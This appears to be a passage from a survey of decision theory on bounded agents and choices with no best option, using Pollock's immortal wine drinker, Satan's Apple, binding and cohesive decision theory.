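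Neither theory settles how many options an agent should think of before choosing. *The Predicament of Choice* (2017) describes two ways limited agents can be irrational. They can choose before considering enough options, or waste time looking for more when they already have enough. An agent could make either mistake and still choose the best option on its list. For example, someone who thinks only of small changes to a bad career plan can still choose the best of those changes.

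### Counting the cost of further search

A maximizer can treat searching for more options as an option with its own losses. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, describes an optimizer who multiplies the probability of finding something better by the value of finding it, subtracts the loss from searching further, and stops when the result falls below zero. Suppose a house hunter has a 20% chance each day of finding a house 30 points better than the best so far, and a day of viewings means a loss of 4 points. Another day is worth 0.2 × 30 − 4 = 2, so the search continues. If the chance falls to 10%, another day is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the search ends.

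Such losses also give the immortal drinker a reason to stop postponing the bounded wine. Suppose each reconsideration of the date takes away 0.01 points. On day 9,999 the wine is worth 99.99, and it never reaches 100, so waiting longer would gain less than the 0.01 points lost by changing the date again. With the unbounded wine, a long enough delay gains more than any fixed loss. Even if each reconsideration took away 50 points, a delay of 100 days would still bring a net gain of 50.

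Schmidtz doubts that people can always calculate when to stop searching. To find the best moment to quit looking for toothpaste, a shopper would need to know the chance of finding a better brand, and learning this may take more effort than the better toothpaste is worth. Schmidtz therefore expects that people who want their lives as a whole to go as well as possible will satisfice in many smaller matters.

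The decision theorist Paul Weirich also takes into account the time and effort of deciding. In a review of *Realistic Decision Theory*, Weirich's book about limited agents, Morton (2005) points out that a shortcut may be the best choice once this effort is included. It might even be rational to make "a maximizing meta-decision never again to maximize". Pollock's procedure of acting on a good plan and improving it could be such a shortcut, and a maximizer could recommend it on the grounds that it gives limited agents the best results. The two sides would then agree about what the rover should do but disagree about why the procedure is rational.

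The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian applied optimality to an agent's program instead of its individual acts. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. As with master plans, finite memory makes the number of possible programs finite, so at least one is optimal.

This gives even an immortal drinker a best program, if the drinker is a machine with a fixed memory and no outside calendar. Suppose it has 10 bits of memory, follows fixed rules and updates its memory once a day. It has only 1,024 possible states, so if a state recurs before it has opened the bottle, it will repeat the same cycle forever and never drink. The best program waits as long as the memory allows and then drinks. But one more bit would double the longest possible wait, so the date depends on the size of the memory, not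 on the wine. The designer also has to find the best program, which may be no easier than finding the best plan.

### Excusing agents when no option is best

Other maximizers apply the rule only to some choices. In *Change in the Decision Sciences*, Weirich (2018) compares theories of rational choice to models in physics. Boyle's law relates a gas's pressure to its volume, assuming constant temperature. A more general law drops this assumption without showing that Boyle's law was wrong about volume. Similarly, the rule to maximize utility holds in a model where agents think without effort and have finitely many options. Outside that model, an agent with no best option has "a good excuse for not maximizing utility". Weirich also does not require agents to maximize when they cannot identify the best option, or when the decision is too unimportant to justify the effort.

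Weirich discusses models of choice in general, but these exceptions cover both of Pollock's objections, that there may be no best plan and that real agents could not find one. Weirich and Pollock can therefore agree about what the rover may do. They disagree about why. Weirich keeps maximizing as the standard and holds that the rover has a good excuse for not meeting it, while Pollock thinks it is the wrong standard for the rover. Weirich accepts that good excuses are common, but the more common they are, the less real agents can use the rule to decide what to do.

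In *Optimization and Beyond*, Jitendranath also asks agents to choose the best option only when one is defined, but considers finite sets of options, where a best option can be missing only if the agent's preferences run in a circle or leave some options unranked. The immortal drinker can rank every pair of days, and the ranking never runs in a circle.

The remedies discussed in that paper therefore do not help with the wine. The economist Amartya Sen's remedy is to choose any option that no other option is better than, but every day is worse than the next. Jitendranath's remedy for circular preferences is to treat all the options in the circle as equally good. With the wine, this would make day 1 as good a choice as day 1,000,000.

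Such remedies are often unnecessary in more realistic cases. If the bottle has a 1% chance of being lost each day, the best plan is to drink on day 99 or 100, just as it was for the mortal drinker. With a daily risk of 0.1%, the best days are 999 and 1,000, and the plan has an expected value of about 368. Any constant daily risk gives this wine a best day, although that day gets later as the risk gets smaller. But a 1% daily risk would not create a best day if the wine doubled in value every day, because each day's delay would still multiply the expected value by 2 × 0.99 = 1.98.

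### Whether any choice is rational when none is best

Philosophers disagree about choices that truly have no best option. Tucker reports Roy Sorensen's view that any choice in such a case is irrational. According to Tucker, Pollock, Schmidtz, Michael Slote and Bruce Langtry instead allow the agent to choose some arbitrarily high option. This is not satisficing in Tucker's strict sense, since the drinker may still want the best wine possible and settle for less only because holding out for more would mean never drinking.

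A widely accepted principle of rational choice supports Sorensen. According to this principle, removing some options cannot make a remaining permissible option impermissible. Rubio (2017) uses it in *God Meets Satan's Apple* to examine which world God could create if every world has a better one. Suppose the drinker may choose day 1,000 out of all the days. The principle implies that they may still choose it when the only options are day 1,000 and day 2,000. But day 2,000 is plainly better, so choosing day 1,000 from those two would be a mistake. The same argument applies to every other day, so none is permissible.

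Sorensen's opponents must therefore reject the principle for choices like this one, and Weirich's idea of an excuse gives them a good reason to. A drinker who picks day 1,000 from the endless list can point out that any other day would also have had a better alternative. A drinker with only two days to choose from doesn't have that excuse. Sorensen's view also has a serious drawback, because it implies that the drinker is irrational whatever they do, even if they have made no error in reasoning.

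Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne take a third position in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). They imagine that God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a life approaches a limit as the life gets longer, they advise picking a very large number of years, since this comes close to the limit. If the value grows steadily without limit, they think the question of which lifespan to choose has no answer. They can still rank the choices, so asking for two years is more rational than asking for one.

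A fixed cutoff would give a definite answer, but an arbitrary one. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adopts one for convenience, allowing agents to choose any option worth at least some very large amount if the values have no least upper bound. With a cutoff of 1,000 points, the drinker may open the unbounded wine on day 1,000 or later. But the unit of value is arbitrary, and if we measured the same wine in half-points, it would reach 1,000 on day 500 and the drinker could open it then.

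Schmidtz discusses Pollock's wine example and suggests that the immortal drinker might resolve to drink by the end of the year, then pick New Year's Eve. That day is no better than the next, but picking a day is better than "sitting on the fence forever". This explains why the drinker should pick a day, but not why they should pick a good one, since drinking tomorrow is also better than never drinking. Schmidtz also holds that a choice is rational only if the agent did not recognize clearly better reasons for an alternative. The suggestion fits badly with this condition, because the drinker knows that New Year's Day would be better.

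### Pollock's rule and endless postponement

Suppose a drinker who uses locally global planning has the unbounded wine and a master plan to open it on day 10. Postponing until day 11 has a marginal expected value of 1, so the change is rational under Pollock's principle. On day 11, postponing until day 12 gains another point. A drinker who makes every such change never drinks the wine, even though the calculated value of the master plan rises by a point each day.

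The same thing happens with the bounded wine if the drinker loses nothing by reconsidering. Each postponement gains less than the one before but always gains something, and never drinking is still worth nothing.

Endless improvements are harmless for Pollock's truck because it has to act when it needs petrol. Nothing similar forces the drinker to act, and each better option is to act later. Deliberation can stall in the same way. Rubio points out that a creator comparing possible worlds would always do better to consider another world than to create the one under consideration, and so might never create anything.

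Whether Pollock's theory leads to endless postponement depends on whether it requires improvements or only permits them. His principle specifies when it is rational to change a plan, which may leave the agent free not to change it. If so, the drinker could keep to day 10, or day 1,000. But the truck could also stay with the first petrol station after discovering the cheaper one, and Pollock's contrast with satisficing depends on the truck having to switch. If improvements are required, the drinker must keep postponing, which conflicts with the tolerant view Tucker finds in Pollock's 1983 article.

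Maximizing among salient options doesn't prevent endless postponement either. A drinker who has only days 10 and 100 in mind will choose day 100, but if she thinks of day 101 before opening the bottle, the rule requires her to wait again.

Arntzenius and colleagues mention Pollock's wine case as resembling their own puzzle about a man in Purgatory. God offers him two later days in Heaven for one day in Hell. At the end of that day, God makes the same offer, and the man accepts it every time, so he spends eternity in Hell. They say he goes wrong by judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The drinker makes a similar mistake, because a plan to drink on day 11 is worth 11 points only if the drinker will carry it out.

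Correcting this mistake doesn't produce a stable answer. If the drinker will never open the bottle later, it is best to open it today. If they will open it on some later day, it is best to wait. Suppose a drinker who always acts on a correct forecast opens the bottle on day 10. They must have foreseen that, if they waited, they would never open it. But on day 11 they would foresee the same thing and open it, so the forecast on day 10 was wrong. The same argument rules out every other day. It also rules out never drinking, because a drinker who foresaw this would open the bottle at once.

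A 1% daily risk of losing the wine prevents endless postponement. On day 98, waiting one more day is worth 0.99 × 99 = 98.01 points, more than the 98 available now. On day 99, waiting is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, which is no improvement, so Pollock's agent drinks. His rule therefore works when delay eventually loses more than it gains, as it does in most practical decisions.

### Satan's Apple and binding

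Looking ahead does not always help. In Satan's Apple, the main example in Arntzenius and colleagues' paper, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and leaving Eden lowers the total by 10. Taking only the first ten pieces is worth about 0.999, while taking the whole apple is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

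If Eve takes only finitely many other pieces, any given piece adds to her total without penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and might as well have this one too. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rationally required to take every piece if she is sure that her present choice will not influence later ones. The wine case is different because postponing is better only if the drinker will eventually drink.

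If Eve could choose all her pieces at once, she could settle on a large finite number. But when the offers come one by one, planning to stop after a million pieces does not help, because she will then have a compelling reason to take the next one. This is a problem for Pollock, whose agents hold their plans defeasibly. Each extra piece would raise the value of the master plan a little, so an agent that had to adopt every improvement would take them all.

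Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve needs the ability to *bind* herself, or commit irrevocably to a plan. They hold that if she lacks this ability, she loses Eden without having been irrational.

Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision because she has extra options, so her success does not excuse a theory that leads an Eve without those options to disaster. Meacham accepts that this would excuse the theory if no other could do better, but constructs one that can. *Cohesive decision theory* tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do at the outset, whether or not they were able to. It allows Eve to stop after a large finite number of pieces.

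The disaster may not show that an agent's reasoning is faulty. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, use the term *discontinuity at infinity* for cases where a series of choices keeps getting better but leads in the limit to something much worse. They argue that if binding and the other proposed solutions fail, such cases undermine "money pump" arguments, which try to show that certain preferences are irrational because an agent with them would accept a series of trades that left it worse off.

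On that view, a drinker who never drinks might still be rational. But this doesn't help Pollock much, because he asks how best to design a limited agent. A designer who knew that the agent might face such a choice would want it to stop waiting at some point.

Pollock could allow for this by letting agents revise a plan only for reasons they had not considered when they adopted it. A sandstorm or a newly discovered petrol station would still justify a change. But a drinker who settled on day 1,000 already knew that day 1,001 would be better, so that fact would not justify revising the plan. Pollock would have to give up the requirement that agents adopt every known improvement, at least where the improvements never end.

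Rules that favour earlier plans can also give bad advice. Meacham acknowledges that cohesive decision theory would recommend that an alcoholic go to a bar she enjoys, because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even though she expects to drink once she is there. Pollock's planner could avoid this by including the chance that she will drink when it first evaluates the plan.
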